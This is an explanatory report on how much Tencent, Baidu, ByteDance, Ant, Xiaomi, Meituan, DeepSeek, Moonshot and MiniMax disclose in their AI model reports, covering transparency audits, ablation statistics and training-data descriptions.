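# How much Chinese technology giants and AI startups disclose in their model reports

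## What is a model report, and which companies are being compared?

A model report is a document in which the developer of an AI model describes what the model is, how the developer built it and how well it performs. Outsiders have few other ways to learn how a model was built, because questioning the finished model does not reveal what text or how many chips the developer used to train it. Companies decide for themselves most of what goes into these reports, and their choices vary widely.

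The comparison covers nine Chinese developers. Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, Ant, Xiaomi and Meituan are technology giants whose main income does not come from selling models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are startups founded to build AI models.

### How a large language model is made

A large language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, each about a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The largest Chinese models of 2026 have nearly three trillion parameters.

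Training starts with pretraining. The developer gathers trillions of tokens of web pages, books and program code, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token that came next and p is the probability the model gave it. The penalty for each token is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. The result, called a base model, can continue a document but makes a poor assistant.

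Post-training turns the base model into a product. Developers usually start with worked examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a checking program, a human or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Post-training alone can produce a new flagship. For example, Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, on its Kimi site as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, released that July.

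Most of the models compared here are mixtures of experts. Many of their layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to its download page, Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* has 78 layers. The first is ordinary, and each of the other 77 has 256 experts plus one shared expert. For each token, the router selects the eight highest-scoring experts, and the shared expert is always used. Each token therefore uses 49 billion of the model's 770 billion parameters, or about 6%. These are called the active parameters. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active number largely determines how much computation each token requires, so a developer that publishes only the total leaves out the more useful figure for estimating cost.

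### The kinds of document

A developer's fullest account of a model is normally its technical report, which describes how the developer built, trained and evaluated the model. Developers usually post these reports online without peer review and can revise them later. Moonshot, for example, posted its report on Kimi K2 in July 2025 and a version with minor updates in February 2026. The report on Kimi K3 is 47 pages long, according to research notes titled *Kimi K3*. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that Moonshot published it together with the weights and three pieces of its training infrastructure.

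A model card is shorter, often sits on the download page, and is meant for people who want to use the model. In the Hy4 preview card, Tencent describes the architecture in detail and gives installation commands, the license, and the results of a blind comparison in which 163 of its own experts rated answers on 203 engineering tasks. It also briefly describes known limitations. Tencent gives little detail about the training data, writing that it scaled the data up and built some of it with in-house specialists, but giving no token count. Cards can be precise on narrower matters. In the *Kimi K3* card, Moonshot lists, for each benchmark, which testing software it used for its own model and where it got its rivals' scores. Some developers also issue a system card, which deals mainly with safety.

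A launch post announces and promotes a model. Moonshot's Kimi post of July 16, 2026 introduced K3 with its benchmark results and left the details of architecture and training to a later report. The newsletter article *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* listed the number of active parameters, the training data and methods, and the license as missing at that point. The technical report followed eleven days after the post. A reader who judged Moonshot's openness in the week of the launch would have been too harsh, and the same could happen with any model only days old.

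Journal papers are rare in this field. DeepSeek's account of R1 appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, which means that outside referees had questioned the authors and could ask for changes. Stock-exchange filings come from a different world altogether. Securities rules, not the research team, set their contents, and a company that misstates its finances there faces legal consequences. They cover spending, revenue and business risks for the whole company and seldom explain how it trained a particular model. Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi and Meituan all file as listed companies, and so does MiniMax, which has traded in Hong Kong since January 2026 according to the consultancy page DataNorth's *MiniMax launches M3*. (The filings that Chinese regulators require before a chatbot goes public are a separate matter and concern safety.)

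Developers use these labels loosely, so a document's label is a poor guide to how much of the model it covers. On the card for its M3 model, MiniMax links to a paper as "the technical report", but the link appears under the heading for one component, the mechanism that reduces the computation needed to process long inputs.

Releasing a model's weights is separate from publishing a report on it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, defines open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone can download, use and modify. It adds that many people reserve the term "open source" for models whose developers also share training data and code, which few do. Chinese usage is looser. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) explains that "open source" mainly means open weights when applied to AI models.

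A company can release a model's weights without publishing a technical report, or the reverse. The newsletter article *Open-Weights Coding Leader* noted that MiniMax released the weights of its M2 model but no technical report. ByteDance published a technical report on Seed1.5-Thinking but did not release the weights. A count of open-weight releases therefore does not show whether giants or startups disclose more.

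### The nine companies

Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat and a very large games business. It first called its language models Hunyuan and now calls them Hy. The newsletter Interconnects ranked Chinese laboratories in the summer of 2025 and found Tencent's licenses unusually strict for a Chinese company. The licenses have loosened since, but sources disagree about the newest one. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that Hy4 has the permissive Apache 2.0 license, while 杨 (2026), in *腾讯旗舰 Hy4 登陆 Ollama 平台*, reports that it has Tencent's own license.

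Baidu operates China's best-known search engine. Its chief executive was one of the country's most vocal advocates of closed models until the company reversed course and released the ERNIE 4.5 weights in June 2025, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Its research arm, Seed, publishes papers on topics ranging from video generation to theorem proving, and Interconnects likened it to Meta's research division, FAIR.

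Ant runs the payment service Alipay and releases its open models, including the Ling series, under the name inclusionAI. Xiaomi makes phones, household appliances and electric cars, and entered the field in 2025 with small models called MiMo. Meituan, a food delivery company, released its first large model, LongCat-Flash, in September 2025. On June 30, 2026, it released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*).

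Among the startups, DeepSeek grew out of the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives R1's size as 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and describes a license that allowed free copying and broad reuse. Moonshot, based in Beijing, kept its first Kimi models closed and began releasing weights after R1 came out. MiniMax, from Shanghai, also started with closed models. It opened its text models in 2025, but its image and video generators were still available only as a paid service in the middle of that year.

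The line between giants and startups is not always clear. Alibaba, the e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models, is not one of the nine companies, but it has ties to both a giant and a startup. Ant is an affiliate of Alibaba, and Alibaba is also a lead investor in Moonshot, according to Interconnects. If Ant and Moonshot publish in similar ways, their shared backer is one possible reason. DeepSeek began with a hedge fund's money, so it never depended on model sales as a startup usually does. MiniMax is now a listed company, and its shares rose by as much as 48% on the launch of its M4 model, as Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) reported.

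The startups don't build smaller models, either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Hy4. The two groups still differ in where their money comes from, and probably in how much they have. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that DeepSeek and Moonshot face tighter limits on computing power and concentrate on a single flagship model, while a company like Alibaba can maintain a whole family of models.

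### The comparison set

The set contains each company's main report from 2025 and the report for a 2026 flagship model. DeepSeek-V3 is the historical reference point. Moonshot and MiniMax each have an extra row because their newest model came with a less detailed document than their previous model did.

| Company | Model | Date | Document | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | technical report | yes |
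| Tencent | Hunyuan-TurboS, Hunyuan-A13B | May and June 2025 | technical reports | A13B only |
| Tencent | Hy4 | November 2026 | model card, system card | yes |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | June 2025 | technical report | yes |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 (provisional) | early 2026 | technical report | not at release |
| ByteDance | Seed1.5-Thinking | April 2025 | technical report | no |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 (provisional) | February 2026 | model card | not at release |
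| Ant | Ling 2.0 | October 2025 | technical report | yes |
| Ant | Ling 2.5 (provisional) | February 2026 | model card | yes |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-7B | May 2025 | technical report | yes |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash (provisional) | January 2026 | technical report | yes |
| Meituan | LongCat-Flash | September 2025 | technical report | yes |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | launch post; fuller report unconfirmed | yes |
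| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | technical report, later a journal paper | yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | technical report | yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | technical report | yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | technical report, 47 pages | yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | launch post, model card | yes, in November |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | technical report | yes |
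| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | model card, paper on one component | yes |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M4 | December 2026 | launch post | promised |

Every company published a technical report for its 2025 model. The 2026 documents vary more, and some from both the technology giants and the startups contain little detail.

Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on November 4 and promised weights and system cards within days. It released both on November 20. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026) says the system card covers safety-testing methods, results and known risks, and mentions no technical report. The card for the August preview linked to papers on components Tencent had adopted from others, but not to a report on the model itself. News coverage is weak evidence of whether a technical report exists, since a reporter may not mention it. The same caution applies to LongCat-2.0.

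*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's announcement of the model as a launch post rather than a technical report, made up mostly of benchmark gains. The weights were out by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The lack of a technical report matters less than it might because the K3 report already covers the base model, but no such report covers the additional post-training that distinguishes K3.1 Pro from K3.

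MiniMax introduced M4, the newest model in this comparison, on December 3 with a post giving 2.74 trillion total and 66 billion active parameters. The company plans to release the weights some weeks later, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). Until then, the testing firm Artificial Analysis lists M4 as a closed-weight model, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). Given what happened with Kimi K3, it would be too early to count M4's missing details against MiniMax.

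The 2026 rows for Baidu, ByteDance, Ant and Xiaomi are provisional because they list releases from early in the year, and any of the four companies may have a newer flagship by December. ByteDance very likely does, since the benchmark paper *EA-Bench* (2026) includes a model called Seed 2.1 Pro. DeepSeek has also updated V4. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists a V4 Pro version numbered 0813 and a V4.1 Flash.

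### Four levels of disclosure depth

Page counts and document types are crude measures, because a long report can pass over the one matter a reader cares about. A finer question is how far a document goes on a given matter, and four levels are enough for most purposes. Suppose a developer trained a model on 20 trillion tokens, 18% of them program code. Its report could treat that invented fact in any of these ways:

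- Silent: the report contains nothing about code in the training data.
- Named: the developer writes that the training data included web pages, books and code.
- Quantified: the developer writes that code made up 18% of 20 trillion tokens.
- Repeatable: the developer also identifies the code repositories and the date of collection, states the rules for removing duplicates and low-quality files, and publishes the scripts, so that another team could assemble nearly the same data.

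Each matter in a report has its own level of disclosure. Tencent's card for the Hy4 preview is quantified on architecture, down to the number of experts in each layer, but only named on training data. Adjectives do not raise the level. Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro had "substantially larger post-training compute" than K3 counts as named, because readers cannot tell from it whether the increase was twofold or twentyfold.

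The scale is coarser than the transparency scores that outside auditors compile, and it measures only what a developer chose to include in its report. A reported figure can still be wrong, and a developer may have run a safety test that its report doesn't mention.

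## How is disclosure measured, and what have the audits found?

Researchers have measured disclosure with yes-or-no checklists, scored by the number of yeses. Three such audits cover at least one of the nine companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 rates companies, an October 2026 audit covers the pretraining documentation of individual models, and a November 2026 audit covers the claims developers make in their technical reports. DeepSeek appears in all three. Only two of the giants appear in any of them, both in the November audit.

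### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as a language model, on which people build other products. Academic researchers, many of them at Stanford, have rated the companies that make these models for transparency since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), uses 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover how a company made its model, including the data, computing power and methods. Thirty cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company responds to misuse.

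Each indicator has a written threshold. A company earns the point for data size by giving the amount of each type of data to one significant figure, such as 4 trillion tokens. The point for language composition is harder to earn, because the company has to list every language that makes up at least 1% of the text, give its share, and explain how it identified the languages. For some indicators, a company can also earn the point by stating that it does not do what the indicator covers, or that a contract forbids it to answer.

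The team contacted 23 companies in April 2025, and seven filled in reports on themselves. For six others, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the team compiled reports from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched in parallel. A Chinese-speaking author reviewed the material that was not in English. Two team members then independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost 10 points, so a company's score depends partly on whether it is willing to correspond with the team.

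The final mean was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The mean had been 58 a year earlier, but that comparison needs care because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the team had made several of the others stricter.

DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. These scores follow from three figures that Wan and colleagues report: the two companies averaged 29, they received the same mark on 88 indicators, and Alibaba alone earned three of the other 12. DeepSeek alone therefore earned nine, which puts it six points ahead.

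The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the scoring sheet from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists the evidence behind DeepSeek's score. Eleven of the company's 32 points were for disclosing how it made R1, the model scored. DeepSeek had published the size of the training data, the type and number of chips, the length of training, and how it divided computing time among the training stages. It had also explained the purpose of each stage, and which models had generated synthetic training data and why. It ranked third of the 13 companies for disclosure about computing power, behind IBM and the business-software company Writer.

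Another 14 points concern the model and its release. A developer that releases open weights earns some of these almost automatically. For instance, the configuration file on the download page was enough to earn the point for a detailed description of the architecture. The last seven points concern use after release, where DeepSeek did worst. It scored zero on usage data, the model's impact and monitoring.

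Some points are easier to earn than others. DeepSeek received one for having a roadmap because it promised "multimodal support and other cutting-edge features" on launch day. It received two for the methods and purposes of its data processing because it said in general terms that it filtered out hate speech, pornography, spam and personal information, though it did not name the techniques. But it received none for the amount of computation in the final training run, because the threshold requires the figure itself, and DeepSeek published only the chip hours from which outsiders can estimate it.

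Much of this evidence comes from outside the R1 technical report. The Stanford team also used the earlier V3 report, policy pages on DeepSeek's website, and the supplement to the *Nature* paper, which supplied details of R1's training eight months after the model's release. The 32 points therefore reflect everything DeepSeek had published about the model by late 2025, which was more than the R1 report alone disclosed in January.

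None of the six giants has a score. Baidu declined to take part, and Wan and colleagues do not list the other five among the companies they contacted. Declining is weak evidence of how open a company is in general. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia also declined, and one of the companies said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

Wan and colleagues compared established technology firms with AI startups, a division close to the one between giants and startups in China. They give means of 46.4 for the established firms and 35.6 for the startups, but these figures do not fit their own grouping. Their text counts xAI as an established firm, yet they could only have reached 46.4 by leaving it out. With xAI included, the six established firms average about 41 and the seven startups about 40, which gives little support to the idea that large companies disclose more. IBM also raises the established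 firms' average considerably. Without it, the other five average about 30.

### The audit of pretraining disclosure

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applies the 24 indicators from the Index that bear on pretraining to 41 entries from 17 model families. An entry is one release, or several variants that a developer documented together. For 27 entries, the developer had released the weights but little of the training material. For the other 14, it had also published the training code and either the data or enough information to reconstruct them. ChatGPT made a first pass through the documents, and both authors then checked every score. The second check reviewed existing records instead of scoring the entries afresh, so the audit has no figure for how often two people would agree.

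The open-weight entries averaged 5.19 points out of 24, and none scored above 10. The more open group averaged 16.07, and none scored below 14. Part of that gap exists because publishing code and data automatically satisfies several indicators. The open-weight average is more relevant to Chinese developers because it shows how little a typical open release contains by this standard. Of the 27 open-weight entries, 23 included the size of the training data, but none described its subject areas well enough to meet the threshold.

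Of the nine companies, only DeepSeek is in this audit. Islam and Zaman scored six of its releases, from its first language model to V4-Flash, a version of V4.

| DeepSeek release | Score out of 24 | Points gained | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | 6 | – | – |
| DeepSeekMoE | 6 | none | none |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 6 | none | none |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | training chips | data processing methods; data processing purpose |
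| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | none | training chips |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | none | which earlier model it derives from |

V4-Flash received points for disclosing the size of the data, the stages of training and their objectives. Its score of 3 is well below the open-weight average.

Islam and Zaman credited a release only with information that its own documents contain or explicitly carry over from an earlier model. A lost point therefore means that the later documents do not settle the question, and Islam and Zaman warn against reading the table as a record of DeepSeek taking information back. The earlier information may still be public and accurate. In its V3 report, for example, which is still available, DeepSeek wrote that it had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. If DeepSeek had trained V3.2 on the same machines without mentioning it, V3.2 would still lose the point for training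 chips.

The thresholds are also all-or-nothing. Meta reported that pretraining Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but Islam and Zaman gave no credit for the figure because Meta had not explained how it arrived at it. They also gave no credit for Meta's breakdown of the training data into four broad categories with percentages. Both disclosures would count as quantified on the four-level scale of disclosure depth. A company can therefore lose a point if it is slightly less thorough than before, or if it is just as thorough about a model whose training is harder to describe.

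Scoring also varies between teams, which is another reason not to rely on differences of one or two points. The Stanford team had already scored DeepSeek on the same 24 indicators as part of the Index, and its marks for R1 add up to 9. Islam and Zaman gave 5 to V3, the base model from which DeepSeek made R1. The two teams differ on how and why data was processed, how long training took and who owned the computers. Some of the difference arises because the Index covers post-training and the October audit does not.

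The length of training is harder to explain that way. The V3 report includes the number of chip hours, a statement that pretraining took less than two months, and a rate of 3.7 days per trillion tokens. The Stanford team multiplied that rate by the 14.8 trillion tokens of training data to get 55 days, and awarded the point. A stricter reader could object that DeepSeek never states the 55 days. The four-point gap between the two teams is larger than the whole decline from DeepSeek's first model to V4-Flash. The decline is still some evidence, because one team applied the same rules to all six releases, but it is small and the scoring is coarse.

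DeepSeek is not unusual in this respect. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of neighboring releases across ten model families. Scores fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. An unchanged total can also hide changes in what is disclosed. The second and third versions of OLMo, a fully open model family, both scored 17, but the third gained three points and lost three others.

### The audit of 40 technical reports

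Both audits above measure whether developers describe what they did. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined whether developers also show that it worked. New models usually differ from their predecessors in architecture, data and length of training all at once, so nobody can tell from a higher score alone which change caused the improvement.

The standard remedy is an ablation, which compares a model with and without one component while everything else stays fixed. OLMoE, a paper on an open mixture-of-experts model, tested whether many small experts work better than a few large ones. It varied the number and size of the experts together to keep the total and active parameters the same, so any difference in performance had to come from the number of experts. Ablations matter because promising ideas often fail them. Türkoğlu cites a study by Narang and colleagues that tried many proposed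 improvements to the standard language-model architecture in one shared program and found that most did not help.

Türkoğlu drew the sample from transformers, a widely used code library for running open models, maintained by the company Hugging Face. On November 13, 2026, the library contained 171 language-model architectures. The documentation for 80 of them linked to no paper. The other 91 led to 82 papers, of which 64 were eligible, and Türkoğlu chose 40 of these at random, with quotas for each period.

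Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, separately coded every report, giving a quotation and page number for each entry. A third, Grok 4.7, resolved their disagreements. A script confirmed that each quotation appears in the report, but it could not check whether the model had interpreted the quotation correctly, and no human has checked the coding.

In 28 of the 40 reports the developers presented some part of the architecture or training as new, and together they made 73 such claims. They backed 19 of the claims (26%) with a controlled ablation. For 20 they offered a comparison in which other things changed as well, and for 34 they offered none. Türkoğlu also checked each report for five good practices:

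- a controlled ablation for every novelty claim
- more than one training run
- rival models retested under the same conditions
- an evaluation by an outside party
- the data mixture, token count and compute all disclosed

No report met more than three of the five, and 24 met none.

Six of the 40 reports come from the nine companies. LongCat-Flash is Meituan's main 2025 report. Youtu-LLM is a Tencent model outside the Hunyuan line. Kimi Linear is an experimental Moonshot model rather than a flagship, and MiniMax-01 came out a few months before MiniMax-M1.

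| Report | Company | Novelty claims | Controlled ablation | Other comparison | No comparison | Practices met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash | Meituan | 9 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Youtu-LLM | Tencent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 5 |

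The six reports include two from giants and four from startups. For one giant's report (Youtu-LLM) and two startups' reports (DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi Linear), the developers retested the rival models themselves under one setup. All six reports give a token count, but only Meituan's report on LongCat-Flash and DeepSeek's on V3 also state the computing power used. The two groups look alike on these points.

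On the data mixture, all six reports received the same mark, "partial", but this is the least reliable column in the audit. Türkoğlu measured the agreement between the two coding models with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the data mixture, the coders agreed on 75% of the reports, but the kappa was only 0.30, which implies they would have agreed on about 64% by chance.

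Agreement was better on the ablation question, with a kappa of 0.67, but this figure covers only the 51 claims that both coders listed. Another 53 appeared on just one coder's list, and Grok selected which of those to keep. The number of claims in a report therefore depends partly on how a language model divides up the developer's sentences. Agreement between two language models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both may misread the text in the same way.

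### A worked comparison of giants and startups

Across the table's rows, the giants supported 1 of their 12 novelty claims (8%) with a controlled ablation, while the startups supported 4 of their 11 (36%). This appears to be a large difference in the startups' favor.

Fisher's exact test shows how easily such a split could arise by accident. There are 23 claims in all, and 5 have a controlled ablation. Suppose those 5 had fallen at random among the 23. The probability that exactly k of them would fall on the giants' 12 claims is

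P(k) = C(12, k) × C(11, 5 − k) / C(23, 5)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the actual result, k = 1, this gives 3,960 / 33,649, or about 0.118. The two-sided test then adds every other outcome that is no more likely than this one. There are two, k = 0 with a probability of 0.014 and k = 5 with 0.024. The total, the p-value, is 0.155. Pure chance would produce a split this lopsided roughly one time in six, whereas researchers conventionally look for less than one in 20.

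Even that overstates the evidence, because the test treats the 23 claims as independent when they are not. A team with the time and spare chips for ablations will probably run several, while a team in a hurry may run none. LongCat-Flash alone supplies 9 of the giants' 12 claims. Without it, the giants supported 1 claim of 3 and the startups 4 of 11, nearly the same rate.

Counting whole reports avoids the problem but leaves a sample of only six. One of the two reports from giants contains at least one controlled ablation, as do three of the four from startups. With so few reports, the p-value would have been 0.067 even if every report from one group had contained an ablation and none from the other had.

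The startups lead only under the stricter standard, which excludes comparisons where other things changed at the same time. Meituan offered comparisons of that kind for six of its nine claims. If any comparison counts as support, the giants backed 8 of 12 claims (67%) and the startups 7 of 11 (64%). The stricter standard is the right one for judging whether a component helps, but a reader who mainly wants to know how much evidence the companies published could reasonably choose the looser one.

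Two reports from the same company can differ just as much. DeepSeek supported two of its three claims for V3 with controlled ablations, but none of its three claims for V4.

### What the audits can and cannot settle

The audits cover four of the 21 rows in the comparison set: LongCat-Flash and three models from the startup DeepSeek (V3, R1 and V4). Baidu, ByteDance, Ant and Xiaomi have no score in any of the audits. Tencent and Moonshot each appear only once, with a model that is not their flagship.

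The missing documents are also a skewed selection. Islam and Zaman included only models with downloadable weights and, with two exceptions, a formal technical report. Türkoğlu included only models with code in a public library and a linked paper. These rules excluded ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, whose weights were never released, and would also exclude a flagship released with only a model card, as Tencent's Hy4 appears to have been. Models with thin documentation are therefore left out of the audits instead of scoring badly. This probably makes disclosure by whichever group publishes less look better than it is, and the effect will grow if more companies replace technical reports with model cards and launch posts.

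Alibaba is the closest to a Chinese giant in the first two audits. Comparing it with DeepSeek does not settle whether giants or startups disclose more, because the order of the two companies depends on the year and the checklist. In the Index, DeepSeek matched Alibaba on almost everything and earned nine points that Alibaba did not. In the October audit, Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored 5, the same as DeepSeek-V3 and higher than DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4-Flash.

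The audits don't reliably show whether the giants or the startups publish more, but they give better evidence of what the two groups have in common. Developers of open-weight models in China and elsewhere routinely publish token counts and training stages, but rarely publish enough detail about their data mixture for others to rebuild it.

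## What do the reports say about training data?

Reports from Tencent, a technology giant, and DeepSeek, a startup, show how much developers disclose about training data beyond a token count, and how much that can change from one flagship model to the next.

The table grades the developers' documents on five topics. Each grade is the highest level that a developer's account of its training data reaches on any part of that topic.

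| Documents | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining sources | Cleaning | Synthetic data | Own user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-TurboS report | quantified (16 trillion) | named | named | quantified in part | silent |
| Hy4 preview card | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 reports, *Nature* supplement, disclosure page | quantified (14.8 trillion) | named | named | quantified in part | named |
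| DeepSeek-V4 report | quantified (32 and 33 trillion) | named | named | named | silent |

Neither company gives enough detail on any of the five for others to repeat the work. Tencent's two rows differ from each other more than its 2025 row differs from DeepSeek's. Some of that gap comes from comparing a technical report with a model card. The comparison also favors DeepSeek's older row, because that row draws on a journal supplement and a policy page as well as the reports.

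### Token counts

Token counts are the easiest figure to find, and both the giants and the startups disclose them. In their 2025 reports, Moonshot gives 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2, Ant 20 trillion for Ling 2.0, Meituan more than 20 trillion for LongCat-Flash and Xiaomi about 25 trillion for MiMo-7B, which is by far the smallest of these models. MiniMax's 7.5 trillion for M1 isn't comparable because it covers only extra pretraining of an existing model.

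*Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) lists how many tokens Tencent used in each stage of training. After the main run of 16 trillion tokens, Tencent trained the model on another 300 billion while quickly lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. Developers call this stage annealing and usually save their best data for it. Tencent then used 30 billion tokens to teach the model to handle inputs of 32,000 tokens, and 20 billion more for inputs of 256,000. These later stages add only about 2% to the total, but they include much of the material closest to what users ask for.

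*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 32 trillion training tokens for the smaller Flash model and 33 trillion for Pro, both more than twice the figure for V3.

These counts are not fully comparable because developers use different tokenizers. A tokenizer that fits more characters into each token gives a lower count for the same text. Tencent specifies that its 16 trillion tokens are counted "in our tokenizer". A count can also include the same document several times. Developers that train on images also have to decide how many tokens each image counts as. Baidu trained ERNIE 4.5 jointly on text and images, according to the download page for its *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B*.

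### Sources and their shares

Tencent is vague about the sources of its 16 trillion tokens. It describes "diverse raw data sources" and models that propose a different mixture for each phase of pretraining, but does not publish the mixtures. For annealing, it lists high-quality pretraining data, code, mathematics, science, instruction data and synthetic samples, but not their proportions. It also says that extensive experiments on the composition brought substantial improvements, but gives no results.

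Tencent is much more exact about its reinforcement learning data than about the trillions of tokens that gave the model most of its knowledge, for which it published no mixture. The first stage of reinforcement learning used 300,000 tasks, with code, mathematics, and logic and science in a ratio of 2:2:1. The second used 160,000 general instructions and kept 10% of reasoning data in the mix.

DeepSeek has described its training data sources in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Stanford CRFM's scoring sheet quotes the *Nature* supplement, in which DeepSeek writes that the V3 base model learned only from plain web pages and e-books. In the V4 report, DeepSeek lists mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". The first list sorts text by where it came from and the second mostly by what it is about. A page of code could count as either a web page or code,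 so the lists don't show whether the share of code rose or fell. DeepSeek does say that for V4 it built a larger multilingual collection, gave priority to scientific papers and technical reports, and partway through training added agentic data, meaning records of a model carrying out tasks with tools.

Two developers, one giant and one startup, give partial figures for the makeup of their training data. Xiaomi writes that mathematics and code made up about 70% of the data in MiMo-7B's second pretraining stage. MiniMax gives the same percentage for science, code, books and reasoning material combined in M1's extra pretraining. Both figures combine kinds of text that a reader would want to see separately.

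*Olmo 3* (2025) is an example of fuller disclosure. Its developers trained the base model on Dolma 3 Mix, a published mixture of 6 trillion tokens. They list the tokens and documents from each source, describe how they chose the proportions, and explain how they repeated the best documents more often. They count each document once, however often it was repeated in training, so it is clear that the counts exclude repeats. The size of the Chinese models would not prevent their developers from publishing a similar list.

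The Hy4 preview card gives the least information of the documents in the table. It doesn't name any source of the pretraining data. Tencent based some training data on the work of in-house specialists, and the card lists their fields, from programming to finance, but not the number of examples. For the final Hy4, Tencent gives rough numbers for one specialty, financial analysis, for which it trained the model on thousands of specialized workspaces and tens of thousands of tasks.

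### Cleaning and filtering

Developers throw away much of what they collect, so the cleaning rules shape a model as much as the sources do. Tencent's description for TurboS is detailed about the order of the steps:

1. Remove duplicate web addresses and filter out unwanted ones.
2. Cut noisy blocks out of each remaining item.
3. Label every item by topic with a classification model.
4. Extract plain text with another model, using separate extractors for science and program code.
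5. Discard badly extracted text with a set of rules.
6. Remove items that closely match others in meaning.

Other models then grade the remaining text for quality. Another team could copy this outline but would have to guess the thresholds, and Tencent doesn't say how much text each step removed. Two teams following the same six steps could therefore end up with very different collections. For example, a strict quality filter trained on textbooks could remove most informal writing.

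Besides the general filters that earned it two points in the Stanford index, DeepSeek describes other measures on a public disclosure page about its models, which Stanford CRFM also quotes. It says that it screens for possible copyright infringement and combines algorithms with manual review to reduce bias, but that some personal information may remain because of the scale of the data. In the V4 report, DeepSeek mentions one newer filter, which removes mass-produced and templated web text to avoid model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models learn from too much machine-written text.

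Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to make the model less useful for attacks, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). The disclosure would be more useful with a figure for how much data was excluded, because a small cut and a near-total exclusion would have very different effects on what the model can do.

### Synthetic data

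Synthetic data is text that a model generated for training. Developers tend to describe it better than they describe web text, perhaps because the methods for producing it are worth presenting as research.

Tencent wanted TurboS to answer easy questions briefly and reason at length only on hard ones. It first trained a model to reason briefly and had it attempt a collection of problems. Correct answers went directly into the training set. When an answer was wrong, Tencent gave the question and the failed attempt to Hunyuan-T1, its dedicated reasoning model, which continued the reasoning. Tencent converted the result to a shorter style and repeated the process until the answer was correct. It then joined the failed attempts and the correct one into a single example. Tencent trained a teacher model on these examples, improved it with reinforcement learning, and used it to generate data for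 the first fine-tuning stage of TurboS.

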